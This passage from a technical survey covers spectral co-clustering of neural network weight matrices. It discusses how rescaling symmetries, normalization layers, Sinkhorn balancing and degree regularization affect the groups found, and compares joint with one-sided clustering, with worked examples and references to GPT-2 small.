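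SPONGE and the split-column method can group units by the size or the sign of their weights, so their groups need a further check against the absolute weights. The share of total absolute weight that falls inside the groups is 0.5 for the opposed-signs matrix and 1 for the separate-blocks matrix.

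## How the scale of weights changes the groups

Taking absolute values of the weights stops their arbitrary signs from affecting a co-clustering, but their arbitrary scale still affects it. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant can change both the normalized cut and the best grouping, even when the network's function stays the same.

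### Which rows and columns have an arbitrary scale

For every positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying row i of W and the bias $b_i$ by c, and dividing column i of the next matrix $W_2$ by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weights reachable this way a scale orbit. Each hidden unit has its own factor, so a layer of 3,072 ReLU units has 3,072 free factors.

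In a layer that uses GELU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the unit's contribution to the next layer. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(10) is about 10.00, so a unit with a total input of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 would contribute 1.00 instead of 0.84. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* therefore leaves GELU layers out of its list of exact symmetries. GPT-2 small uses GELU, so the rows of its MLP input matrix have a definite scale.

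In a gated MLP, the rows of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ can be rescaled without changing the MLP's function, but the rows of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ cannot. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the exact rescaling, which multiplies a hidden unit's row of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ by c and divides its column of $W_2$ by c. A hidden unit's degree is therefore arbitrary in $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ but meaningful in $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a gated MLP still has one free factor per hidden unit, as many as a ReLU MLP.

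Rescaling the layers can change the score substantially. Suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer, and W and $W_2$ have the same total absolute weight. W consists of two separate blocks of equal volume, while $W_2$ spreads its weight evenly over both groups. The normalized cut of the whole network is 0.5. Multiplying W and its biases by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 lowers it to about 0.01, because nearly all the weight is now in W. If the analyst clusters W alone, a factor common to all its entries cancels in the normalized matrix, so only scaling that differs between rows or between columns matters.

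### One enlarged row

In the 4 by 6 matrix with weight 4 inside its two blocks and 1 outside, multiply the first output row by 10. The in-group share stays at 0.8, but the normalized cut of the two blocks rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the second singular value falls from 0.60 to about 0.48. For a general factor c it is given by

$$\sigma_2^2=0.6\left(\frac{8}{c+9}-\frac{1}{2c+3}\right)$$

which gives about 0.20 for c = 100.

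Dividing by the degrees corrects only part of the change. An output unit's coordinate is a weighted average of its inputs' coordinates, so multiplying its row by a constant doesn't change the weights in that average. But the inputs' coordinates are averages over the output units, and the enlarged row has more weight in those. Its share of each right input's weight rises from 1/10 to 10/19, which moves the right inputs towards the wrong group. K-means still separates the blocks. When the coordinates are scaled to put the left inputs at 1, the upper outputs are at about 0.7, the right inputs at −2.4 and the lower outputs at −3.6.

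They survive because the enlarged row follows the block pattern exactly. Suppose instead that the first output's weights on the right inputs are 3, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1:

```
original            first row times 10

4 4 4 3 0 0         40 40 40 30  0  0
4 4 4 1 1 1          4  4  4  1  1  1
1 1 1 4 4 4          1  1  1  4  4  4
1 1 1 4 4 4          1  1  1  4  4  4
```

The method finds both blocks in the original matrix. After rescaling, it groups the fourth input with the left inputs, because 30 of that input's total weight of 39 now comes from the first output. Moving the fourth input to the left group raises the normalized cut from 0.40 to 0.56 in the original matrix, but lowers it from 0.58 to 0.38 in the rescaled one. Because a lower cut counts as better, a more thorough search for the best split would not correct the error. If the layer uses ReLU, both matrices can be part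 of networks that compute the same function.

In a large layer, a single unit's irregular weights can also hide the blocks. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and one output unit has a share ρ of the layer's total absolute weight. The variation among that unit's weights produces a singular value of roughly $0.76\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where 0.76 is the standard deviation of the absolute weights divided by their mean. With one row enlarged 100 times in a ReLU layer of GPT-2 small's dimensions, this singular value is about 0.13, while the noise in the other rows reaches only about 0.04. Blocks with a singular value below 0.13 would rank below that unit, and a method that keeps only the second pair of singular vectors would miss them.

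### Fixing each unit's incoming norm

Filan and colleagues met this problem when they trained networks with a penalty that rewards low normalized cuts. Training could satisfy the penalty by rescaling units, since many weights close to zero make a graph easier to cut. They therefore applied a correction after every training step. For each hidden unit i, in layer order, it has three parts:

1. Compute $x=\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}^2+b_i^2}$, the length of the unit's incoming weights and bias taken together.
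2. Multiply row i of W and the bias by √2/x, so that this length becomes √2.
3. Multiply column i of the next matrix by x/√2, which keeps the function the same.

They chose √2 to keep the benefits of a standard way of initializing the weights of ReLU networks. All rescaled copies of a network end up with the same weights, because any factor c on a row also multiplies x and cancels. The paper describes this step only for the networks trained with the penalty, as does *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a thesis that restates the procedure.

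Rows of equal length can still have very different degrees. A unit with a single weight of √2 has a degree of 1.4, whereas one that spreads the same length evenly over 768 inputs has a degree of 39. Squaring the weights would make the degrees equal apart from the effect of the biases, which count towards the length but do not appear in the graph. If a unit's bias is seven times as large as the length of its weights, those weights have a length of 0.2, a seventh of the length in a unit without a bias.

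One can also choose different weights that compute the same function. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) balances the norms of the weights across layers with an iterative procedure. For a single hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weight vectors have lengths a and b, balancing makes both lengths $\sqrt{ab}$. The product ab is the same for every rescaled copy, so it measures the unit's strength independently of scaling. Fixing the incoming length moves all of this strength into the next matrix, while balancing leaves half of it, on a logarithmic scale, in W. Both methods remove the arbitrary factors, but they can lead to different groups because they give the rows of W different degrees.

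*A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (Ding, 2026) measured the typical size of the weights in each row and column of 70-million-parameter language models with gated MLPs. In the up-projection, rows with large weights belonged to hidden units whose outgoing weights were also large, with a median correlation of 0.93. Arbitrary rescaling would instead pair large incoming weights with small outgoing ones. On the paths where sizes matched, the product of the two sizes varied 14 to 25 times as much as their ratio, both on a logarithmic scale, so most of the variation reflected real strength rather than arbitrary scale.

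The differences were also modest. Early in training, a row one standard deviation above the median was about 10 to 14% larger than the median, and in the MLPs the spread later shrank. A tenfold difference would be extreme in such models. A penalty on squared weights also discourages unbalanced units, because $c^2a^2+b^2/c^2$ is smallest when the two lengths, $ca$ and $b/c$, are equal. A clusterability penalty, as in Filan and colleagues' experiments, favors unbalanced units instead.

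### Folding in normalization layers

Normalization layers add more arbitrary scale factors. Batch normalization, common in image networks, takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its average over a batch of data, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned gain. Zhao and colleagues explain that the scale of the weights before this step is arbitrary even without a compensating change elsewhere, because making a row ten times larger also makes the standard deviation ten times larger, and the division cancels the change.

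The remedy is to fold the normalization into the weights. Hod and colleagues multiply the weights by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}$$

where γ is the unit's gain, s is the running estimate of its standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The folded row no longer depends on the original row's scale, apart from the tiny effect of ε. If a ReLU follows, one can still enlarge the gain and shift and shrink the next layer's weights, so folding removes one free factor per unit and leaves another.

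In a transformer, the normalization comes before the MLP and affects the columns. LayerNorm standardizes the residual stream to a vector $\hat x$, then multiplies coordinate j by a gain $g_j$ and adds a shift $s_j$. The MLP input matrix therefore computes

$$\sum_j W_{ij}(g_j\hat x_j+s_j)+b_i=\sum_j (W_{ij}g_j)\,\hat x_j+\Big(b_i+\sum_j W_{ij}s_j\Big)$$

Making the layer norm's gain $g_j$ and shift $s_j$ ten times larger and column j ten times smaller leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the column's scale in the stored matrix is arbitrary. The product $W_{ij}g_j$ is unaffected by this rescaling, so it is the weight to cluster. For GPT-2 small, this is the only correction needed to remove arbitrary positive factors from the MLP input matrix, because GELU fixes the scale of the rows. The up-projection of a gated MLP also needs the row correction.

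### Alternating row and column rescaling

Sinkhorn balancing, which Kluger and colleagues applied to gene tables, removes row and column factors together by dividing each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeating until neither step changes the matrix much. For a matrix with m rows, n columns and only positive entries, *A hypercontractive proof of the sharp bound for cancellative pairs* (2026) gives a short proof that multiplying the rows and columns by suitable positive factors makes every row sum to 1/m and every column sum to 1/n. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) states the theorem for square matrices, where the balanced matrix is unique and the alternating steps converge to it. The balanced matrix is also unique for rectangular matrices.

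Balancing cancels any positive factors that multiply the rows and columns of A. Let R and C be diagonal matrices of such factors, and suppose balancing turns RAC into $D_1(RAC)D_2$. This equals $(D_1R)\,A\,(CD_2)$, which is a balanced version of A. Since A has only one balanced version, A and RAC have the same balanced matrix, and therefore the same singular vectors and groups. In the regular 4 by 6 matrix with an enlarged row, the first division of the rows already restores equal row sums and equal column sums, and the second singular value returns to 0.60.

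On the irregular matrix, the corrections compare as follows:

| Matrix | Second singular value | Group of the fourth input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | Right |
| First row times 10 | 0.68 | Left |
| First row times 10, then incoming norms fixed | 0.62 | Right |
| First row times 10, then Sinkhorn balancing | 0.64 | Right |

The rescaled matrix has the highest singular value and the only wrong group, so a high value does not guard against this error.

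For squared weights, the equivalent procedure rescales all rows to the same root mean square, then does the same for the columns, and repeats. *Gradient Multi-Normalization for Stateless and Scalable LLM Training* (2025) applies this procedure to gradients and shows that it amounts to Sinkhorn's algorithm on the squared entries. It also shows that the procedure converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

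Balancing also erases real differences in strength. If the 4 by 6 matrix had a fifth output unit with random weights around 0.001, degree normalization would leave it almost no influence on the inputs' coordinates. Balancing would give each of the five outputs a fifth of the total weight, so the new unit's random weights would count as much as the structured weights of any other output.

Ding tested whether such differences matter in one trained 70-million-parameter model from a single training run. Removing the arbitrary part, which is the ratio between the two sides of each path, changed the loss by about one part in ten million. Equalizing the units' real strengths while keeping each matrix's overall norm raised the loss by 0.14 nats per token for the attention queries and keys, 0.07 for the values and attention outputs, and 0.01 for the MLP. In the MLP, equalizing only the weakest tenth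 of the units caused about half of that increase, twice as much as equalizing only the strongest tenth. Balancing therefore discards information that the network uses, but little in the MLP.

Zeros are another hazard. In the matrix

```
1 1
0 1
```

the first output reads both inputs equally. Repeated balancing shrinks its weight on the second input towards zero, and the result approaches two perfectly separate pairs. In a pruned network, where training has set many weights to exactly zero, balancing can therefore create blocks by removing a real connection.

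### Inputs that are nearly silent

A large weight on an input that hardly varies has little effect. If one input has a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the first contributes a typical variation of 0.05 and the second 0.5. An analyst can allow for this by using

$$A_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is now the standard deviation of input j over a sample of data. When the inputs are the ReLU units of an earlier layer, this also removes their arbitrary factors, because enlarging a unit's activation by c makes its outgoing weights smaller by c. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves the same cancellation for a whole unit: the variance of its activation times the squared length of its outgoing weights does not change, whereas rescaling can rearrange a ranking by variance alone in any way.

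Each row still has an arbitrary factor, but multiplying row i by the length of unit i's outgoing weight vector cancels it without erasing the unit's strength. In a ReLU network, if input j changes by $s_j$, the resulting change in the next layer's weighted sums through hidden unit i has a length of at most the new edge weight, because the slope of ReLU is never more than 1.

Without data on a layer's inputs, its weights can partly indicate how large those inputs are. In *SINQ*, a paper on storing language models in fewer bits, Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025) found that columns with a small spread of weights tended to receive large inputs in all the models they tested, including Qwen, Phi and Llama models. Raw weights therefore tend to exaggerate the influence of small inputs. Dividing each column by its spread partly corrects this but creates extreme entries within rows, so their method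 alternates between scaling columns and rows, as Sinkhorn's algorithm does. The resulting column factors predict the average absolute input better than the original column spreads do.

Equalizing the columns only partly corrects for differences in input scale. In a simplified one-layer model, Muller and colleagues found that the spread of a column's weights was inversely proportional to the square root of its input's scale. An input 100 times as large as the others would then have weights a tenth as large. Equalizing the columns multiplies those weights by 10 relative to the others, whereas weighting by activation multiplies them by 100. Activation data therefore still adds information, but using it makes the groups depend on the chosen sample. The choice of $s_j$, the measure of input scale, also matters. An input that always equals 5 acts only as a bias, and its standard deviation is zero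 even though its average absolute value is large.

### Convolution kernels

In a convolutional network, the edge weight between two channels depends on how the analyst reduces the kernel, the grid of weights connecting them, to one number. The sum of absolute values is larger, relative to the square root of the sum of squares, for kernels whose weight is spread over many entries. For a 3 by 3 kernel of nine ones, the sum is 9 and the root is 3, while for a kernel with a single nonzero weight of 3, both are 3. When kernels differ in size but have weights of similar size, the sum also gives the larger kernels more weight relative to the root.

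Neither the sum of a kernel's absolute weights nor the square root of the sum of their squares describes the kernel's effect on every image. A kernel whose only nonzero weights are 1 and −1 gives zero on any flat area, yet its absolute sum is 2. The square root is proportional to the typical size of the response if the pixels are uncorrelated, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. The scale corrections apply unchanged to convolutional layers, because rescaling a ReLU channel multiplies all its incoming kernels by one factor and divides all its outgoing kernels by the same factor.

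### Tiny groups and regularized degrees

In some of Filan and colleagues' networks, a few nearly disconnected units formed a group of their own. *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (2018) examines this problem in sparse graphs, where by chance some small sets of nodes are connected to the rest by only one edge. If such a set has g nodes and no loops, it contains g − 1 edges, and the edge leaving it accounts for 1/(2g − 1) of its volume. For ten nodes that is about 5%, compared with 20% for each true block of the 4 by 6 matrix, so plain spectral clustering tends to cut off the small set first. In one test, a graph's edges were split at random into two halves, one for clustering and one for checking. The groups from plain spectral clustering scored much worse on the held-out edges, whereas the regularized version did not overfit in this way.

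A dense layer has no hanging sets in this strict sense, but a few units with tiny weights to everything else act similarly. The regularized degrees of Rohe and colleagues, with their added constant τ, guard against such groups:

$$\hat A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{(d_i+\tau)(d'_j+\tau)}}$$

Suppose the regular 4 by 6 matrix gains one output and one input that connect only to each other, with weight 0.01. Without τ, this pair has a singular value of 1, larger than the 0.60 of the pattern that separates the blocks. With τ set to the average degree, which is 10, the pair's singular value falls to about 0.001 and the block pattern's to 0.33, so the block pattern again has the second-largest singular value. The pair's coordinates in the block pattern's singular vectors are zero, so k-means assigns the pair to a group arbitrarily.

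A single τ affects the two sides of a rectangular layer differently. In GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix, the average degree over all units is 1.6 times the average output degree but 0.4 times the average input degree. Setting τ separately for each side, using that side's average degree, would treat the two sides alike.

Regularizing the degrees makes very strong units more of a problem. As τ grows, the normalized matrix approaches A/τ, in which an enlarged row keeps its full size relative to the other rows. In the regular matrix with its first row multiplied by 10, setting τ to the average degree of 39 lowers the second singular value from 48% of the first to 26%. Sinkhorn balancing, by contrast, handles the enlarged row but cannot balance the matrix with the isolated pair. The extra output would need a fifth of the total weight and the extra input a seventh, but the only weight either unit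 has is the one connecting them, which cannot equal both shares. An analyst should therefore set disconnected units aside before balancing and report them separately.

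## What joint grouping adds to clustering one side

After deciding how to handle the signs and scales of the weights, an analyst can look for groups of output units in two ways. Dhillon's method groups the output and input units together. One-sided spectral clustering groups only the output units, using their pairwise similarities. For one natural similarity measure, both methods give every output unit identical coordinates.

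### The same coordinates from one side

Let A be the nonnegative matrix of edge weights, with row degrees $d_i$ and column degrees $d'_j$ on the diagonals of D and D′. Define the similarity of output units i and h as

$$S_{ih}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ij}A_{hj}}{d'_j},\qquad\text{or}\qquad S=A\,D'^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Two output units are similar if they put weight on the same inputs, and an input that many units use counts for less. The proof has three steps:

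1. The degree of unit i in S is $\sum_h S_{ih}=\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{d'_j}\sum_h A_{hj}=\sum_j A_{ij}=d_i$, the same as its degree in A.
2. Normalizing S by these degrees therefore gives $D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}=\hat A\hat A^{\top}$, where $\hat A$ is the normalized matrix of Dhillon's method.
3. Since $\hat A v_k=\sigma_k u_k$ and $\hat A^{\top}u_k=\sigma_k v_k$, it follows that $\hat A\hat A^{\top}u_k=\sigma_k^2u_k$. The eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of $\hat A$, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

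One-sided clustering by normalized cut takes the leading eigenvectors and divides each entry by the square root of the unit's degree. This gives the same vectors p that Dhillon's method computes. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values in Dhillon's method, and because singular values are never negative, squaring them doesn't change the order of the vectors.

In the 4 by 6 matrix with weight 4 inside its two blocks and 1 outside, the similarity between two output units is 51/10 = 5.1 if they are in the same block and 24/10 = 2.4 if they are in different blocks. Each row of S sums to 2 × 5.1 + 2 × 2.4 = 15, which is the output unit's degree in A. The second eigenvalue is (10.2 − 4.8)/15 = 0.36, which is 0.6². The normalized cut of the two output groups in S is 0.64, while the joint cut of the same blocks is 0.40, so scores from the two methods are not comparable even when the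 groups agree.

Rohe and colleagues interpret their algorithm this way. In an unweighted graph, the entries of $AA^{\top}$ count the neighbours that two rows share, and those of $A^{\top}A$ count the neighbours that two columns share. The algorithm's name, DI-SIM, refers partly to these two similarities.

Each input coordinate is a weighted average of the output coordinates, scaled up, so an analyst who has clustered only the output units can place the inputs among them afterwards without a second decomposition. With this normalization, joint grouping adds a pairing of output groups with input groups and a k-means step shared by both sides, but no information about which output units resemble one another. This fits the newsgroup tests by Zha and colleagues, in which a one-sided method that also used a singular vector did nearly as well as joint grouping on balanced mixtures.

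### What the shared k-means step changes

The shared step can still move an output unit from one group to another, because the inputs affect where k-means puts its centres. Take four output units and seven inputs:

```
12  0  0  0  0  0  0
12  0  0  0  0  0  0
 0  4  4  4  4  4  4
 6  1  1  1  1  1  1
```

The first two outputs connect only to the first input, the third connects only to the other six, and the fourth has half of its weight on the first input and half on the other six. If we scale the coordinates so that the first input is at 1 and the others are at −1, the first two outputs are at 1.12, the third is at −1.12, and the fourth is at 0.

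The best solution for k-means on the outputs alone groups the fourth output with the third, giving a squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.83 if the fourth joins the first two. When the inputs are included, the best solution groups the fourth output with the first two, giving an error of 0.89 instead of 0.93. This is because six inputs sit near the third output, so moving that group's centre towards the middle adds more error than it did with the outputs alone.

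Neither answer is better, since the fourth output belongs equally to both sides. A difference between the joint and one-sided groups may therefore reflect only the number of inputs on each side. Only a fifth of the points in GPT-2 small's layer are inputs, so the inputs will rarely move a unit to another group unless it lies near a boundary.

### Other ways to compare rows

Most one-sided methods do not use S. An analyst might run k-means on the rows of A as they stand, or compare rows by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) or by correlation. These methods can disagree with co-clustering, and the reason lies in how they weight the inputs. From the SVD of $\hat A$ it follows that

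$$\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,(p_{ik}-p_{hk})^2=\sum_j\frac{1}{d'_j}\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{d_i}-\frac{A_{hj}}{d_h}\right)^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is unit i's coordinate on the k-th vector. The right side compares how two units divide their weight among the inputs, and gives differences on rarely used inputs more importance. Spectral co-clustering departs from this distance in two respects: it drops the weaker patterns, and it gives those it keeps equal importance instead of weighting them by $\sigma_k^2$.

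The following matrix separates the methods:

```
12  8  2  0
 8 12  2  0
12  8  0  2
 8 12  0  2
```

All four rows have the same sum and the same Euclidean length, so raw distance, cosine and correlation rank the pairs identically. The squared distance is 8 between rows 1 and 3 and 32 between rows 1 and 2, so all three measures group row 1 with row 3. The normalized method divides the squared differences by the column degrees, which are 40 for the first two inputs and 4 for the last two. The squared distance becomes 8/4 = 2 between rows 1 and 3 and 32/40 = 0.8 between rows 1 and 2, so this method groups row 1 with row 2.

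Grouping by the raw rows is better if the first two inputs really have more influence on the outputs, while the normalized grouping is better if their columns are large only because of an arbitrary scale. Joint grouping doesn't cause this difference, because dividing each column by the square root of its degree before a one-sided k-means also gives the normalized grouping.

The methods also differ in whether row scale affects them. The rows (5, 5, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 10, 10) are far apart in raw distance, but their cosine similarity and correlation are both 1, and their p's are the same.

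Keeping the patterns at equal importance helps when groups differ only slightly. Qing proves that in a noiseless block matrix, where no group's connection pattern is a combination of the others', the points of two row groups with $m_g$ and $m_h$ units are always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_g}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

apart in the plain left singular vectors. The distance depends on the sizes of the groups and not on how much their connections differ. In the raw rows, the distance shrinks with the difference. With noise, this advantage lasts only as long as the weak pattern remains among the leading singular vectors.

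### Groups that differ on only a few inputs

Suppose m units form two equal groups whose typical weights differ on only a small number s of their n inputs. On those s inputs, one group's weights average μ standard deviations above the mean, and the other group's average μ below. This difference is a pattern of strength $\mu\sqrt{ms}$ in units of the noise. By a standard result of random matrix theory, a single pattern in an m by n matrix of independent noise affects the leading singular vectors only if its strength exceeds $(mn)^{1/4}$.

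GPT-2 small's MLP output matrix has 768 rows and 3,072 columns, so the limit is 39.2. With s = 4 and μ = 0.6, the pattern's strength is 33.3, which is below the limit, so in a large matrix of this shape the leading singular vectors would be essentially unrelated to the groups. Joint and one-sided spectral clustering would both fail, because they use the same vectors.

A method that selects columns can succeed on the same matrix. Any two of the four informative columns have a correlation of about 0.26 across the 768 rows, while the largest chance correlation among all 4.7 million pairs of columns is about 0.19. An analyst can therefore find the four columns by their correlations and then add them up, which puts about 88% of the rows in the right group.

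Sparse singular vectors apply the same idea to rows and columns at once, and here choosing them together does improve the row groups. It is safer to start the alternating updates from a few strongly correlated columns than from the ordinary singular vector, which is noise here.

The MLP input matrix has the same limit of 39.2 but four times as many rows, so the same difference between groups has a strength of 66.5. Plain spectral clustering would misplace about 15% of the hidden units, compared with 12% for someone who already knew which four inputs mattered. A sparse method could improve the grouping only slightly, unless other patterns in the weights are strong enough to push this one out of the leading vectors.

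### When one side is much longer

In *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, Florescu and Perkins (2015) found a case where a one-sided method clearly beats the SVD. They study random graphs with m units on the short side and n on the long side, each side split into two groups. Two units on opposite sides are connected with probability δf if their labels match and (2 − δ)f if they do not, so f is the average edge density. The task is to find the groups on the short side.

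Plain SVD assigns each row by the sign of its entry in the second left singular vector of A, which is also the second eigenvector of $AA^{\top}$. Florescu and Perkins propose setting the diagonal of $AA^{\top}$ to zero before computing that eigenvector, a step that Qing's later algorithm also uses. Three magnitudes decide which method works:

| Part of $AA^{\top}$ | Approximate strength |
|---|---|
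| Pattern of the two groups | $(\delta-1)^2\,mn f^2$ |
| Chance variation off the diagonal | $\sqrt{mn}\,f$ |
| Chance variation on the diagonal | $\sqrt{nf\log m}$ |

For fixed δ, and ignoring logarithms and constants, the group signal exceeds the off-diagonal noise once f is above $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2}$, but it exceeds the diagonal noise only once f is above $m^{-2/3}n^{-1/3}$, which is higher when n is larger than m. Between these densities, deleting the diagonal recovers nearly all labels, while the plain SVD fails. Florescu and Perkins prove that at a constant times the higher density, the leading singular vectors have almost all their weight on a vanishing share of the rows and are nearly uncorrelated with the groups.

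The two densities differ by a factor of $(n/m)^{1/6}$. This factor is 10 if the long side is a million times longer than the short side, which can happen in the logic problems that motivated the work. For the four-to-one ratio in GPT-2 small, it is 1.26. The theorem does not cover that case, because with 768 units on the short side it requires about 1.5 million on the long side.

Dense weights reduce the benefit further. Florescu and Perkins expect a dramatic gain only if the matrix is both very lopsided and very sparse, so that the average fourth power of its entries is much larger than the square of their average second power. The ratio of these two quantities is 100 for an unweighted graph with 1% of its edges present, but only 3 for normally distributed weights.

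Dividing by the degrees also removes part of the problem. In an unweighted graph whose inputs all have the same degree, the diagonal entries of $\hat A\hat A^{\top}$ are all equal, so subtracting them leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The comparison with the plain SVD may therefore overstate the advantage over Dhillon's method.

Ndaoud, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2019), in *Improved clustering algorithms for the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, explain why deleting the diagonal of $AA^{\top}$ does so little harm. The noise's expected contribution to $AA^{\top}$ lies entirely on the diagonal and grows with the long side, whereas removing the diagonal weakens the group pattern only by a factor of 1 − 1/m. They add a second stage that repeatedly relabels every row by a vote of all the other rows, weighted by shared connections. They prove that, after this stage, all labels are correct with probability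 approaching one, under weaker conditions than earlier work required.

In their simulations, the advantage depended on the matrix's shape. With 300 units to group and about 17,000 on the other side, deleting the diagonal clearly beat the plain SVD, and the voting stage did nearly as well as a procedure given every label except the one it was predicting. As the long side shrank towards 340 units, the methods performed almost equally well. *Minimax Optimal Clustering of Bipartite Graphs with a Generalized Power Method* (2022) extends the spectral step to more than two groups by taking one eigenvector per group and running k-means on the rows.

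Diagonal deletion has no direct counterpart in the rectangular matrix $A$, because the diagonal appears only after multiplying $A$ by its transpose. An analyst who uses it has to assign the inputs to groups afterwards. When both sides have the same number of groups, Qing's algorithm repeats the whole procedure on $A^{\top}A$, and the analyst must then match the two sets of labels.

### Output groups with overlapping inputs

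Pairing becomes a handicap when several output groups use the same inputs. The earlier matrix with three output groups and two input groups showed this for unequal numbers of groups, but equal numbers do not prevent it:

```
4 4 0
4 4 0
0 4 4
0 4 4
4 0 4
4 0 4
```

Suppose a layer has three output groups and three inputs, and each output group reads a different pair of inputs. The second and third singular values of the normalized matrix are both 0.5. If we plot the units by the corresponding singular vectors, the output groups and inputs alternate around a regular hexagon, with each input halfway between the two output groups that read it.

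Joint k-means with three groups finds the right output groups but must assign each input to only one of its two neighbouring groups. Assigning them all clockwise or all anticlockwise gives the same error, so the pairing is arbitrary, and either choice leaves half of the total weight outside the groups. One-sided clustering finds the same three output groups. Averaging the weights from each input to each group then shows that every group receives input from two inputs, and these averages account for all the weight.

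The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of input groups. With four, an output group could take input from any of 15 combinations of one or more groups, but one-to-one pairing can represent only four of these. In GPT-2 small, all 3,072 hidden units of an MLP read from the same 768 stream coordinates, so there is little reason to expect each coordinate to be used by only one group. If all 15 patterns occurred, however, spectral coordinates would have to separate them in at most three informative dimensions, and one-sided clustering would be less reliable in noisy weights than it is in this clean example.

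### Units that share inputs but not outputs

Neither joint nor one-sided clustering of W uses the hidden units' outgoing weights in $W_2$. Suppose a ReLU network has four hidden units. Units 1 and 2 receive only the first input, and units 3 and 4 receive only the second. Units 1 and 3 feed only the first output, and units 2 and 4 feed only the second. Clustering W correctly gives the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and clustering $W_2$ correctly gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

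Clustering the whole network as one graph does not determine which pair of hidden groups to choose. If all weights are 1, the two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs form a ring of eight nodes. There are four ways to cut the ring into two equal arcs, and each gives a normalized cut of 0.5. Two of them produce the first pair of hidden groups, and the other two produce the second.

Doubling W and halving $W_2$ breaks the tie without changing the network's function. The first grouping then scores 0.2 and the second 0.8. Halving W and doubling $W_2$ reverses the result, so which grouping the analyst sees depends on the arbitrary scale of the layers.

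Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested whether the two kinds of group agree in trained networks. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, published in 2022, they trained more than 300 small networks to classify handwritten digits and measured the similarity of hidden units in four ways:

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across images | upstream |
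| Input sensitivity | small changes to the image affect both through the same pixels | upstream |
| Output sensitivity | changing either unit moves the final scores in the same or opposite direction | downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the other | downstream |

Each of the four measures had a raw and a normalized version, making eight in total. For every layer and each of these eight versions, the researchers searched for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of similarity that falls within groups minus the share expected from the units' total similarities.

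Input sensitivity is closely related to one-sided clustering of weights. In a first hidden layer of ReLU units, a unit's sensitivity to the pixels is its row of W when the unit is active and zero otherwise. The input-sensitivity measure for two units is the absolute dot product of their rows, multiplied by the share of images on which both are active.

Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families produced very different groups. They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. Wider and deeper networks showed the same split. The measures might have differed only because several groupings were equally good, so they also scored the groups from each measure on the similarities of the others, and this confirmed the overall pattern.

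Lange and colleagues also analysed 100 untrained networks of each architecture. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was present before training, while agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training slightly increased agreement between the two families. They caution that digit classification may have no meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of group might align better in larger models or more structured tasks.

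Later measurements provide only indirect evidence on this question. Ding found that the sizes of incoming and outgoing weights match, but this does not answer it, because two units with equally large weights can still respond to entirely different inputs and produce entirely different outputs.

For graphs in which the same nodes send and receive, Rohe and colleagues measure each node's mismatch as the distance between its coordinates as a sender and as a receiver. In a network of emails among 154 employees of the energy company Enron, the director of regulatory and government affairs had the largest distance with two pairs of singular vectors, and an energy trader had the largest with five. An analyst cannot use this distance for hidden units, because their two sets of coordinates come from separate decompositions of W and $W_2$, but can cluster the hidden units twice, once by each matrix,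 and count how many fall into each combination of groups.

### Whether residual-stream coordinates can form groups

Joint grouping mainly adds the pairing with input groups, but in a transformer this pairing has the weakest foundation. One can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, so a group of stream coordinates may reflect the choice of axes rather than the model.

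If the method takes absolute weights, a rotation can erase the output groups too, as when the rows (5, 5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 5, 5) became (6, 4, 0, 0) and (6, −4, 0, 0). The signed dot product of the two rows, however, is 20 both before and after, and the squared length of each remains 52. In general, a rotation Q replaces W by WQ, and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top}=WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}=WW^{\top}$$

One-sided clustering of signed rows, by distance or cosine, gives the same groups whichever axes the residual stream uses. With co-clustering of absolute or squared weights, the groups may change with the axes. The drawback of signed clustering is that it separates units that use the same inputs when their weight vectors are perpendicular.

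Training may have singled out the actual axes even though the architecture does not, but the evidence for this is thin. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 study of Meta's OPT models, ran ten texts through a model with 2.7 billion parameters and plotted individual stream coordinates across its layers. Coordinate 13 clearly separated news articles, machine-learning papers and code, but others it plotted did not. The study concedes that directions not aligned with the coordinate axes may be a better choice.

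*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for individual units, but it concerns hidden units. It reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to find interpretable directions. The paper uses the neurons directly to trace which parts of a model cause its output.

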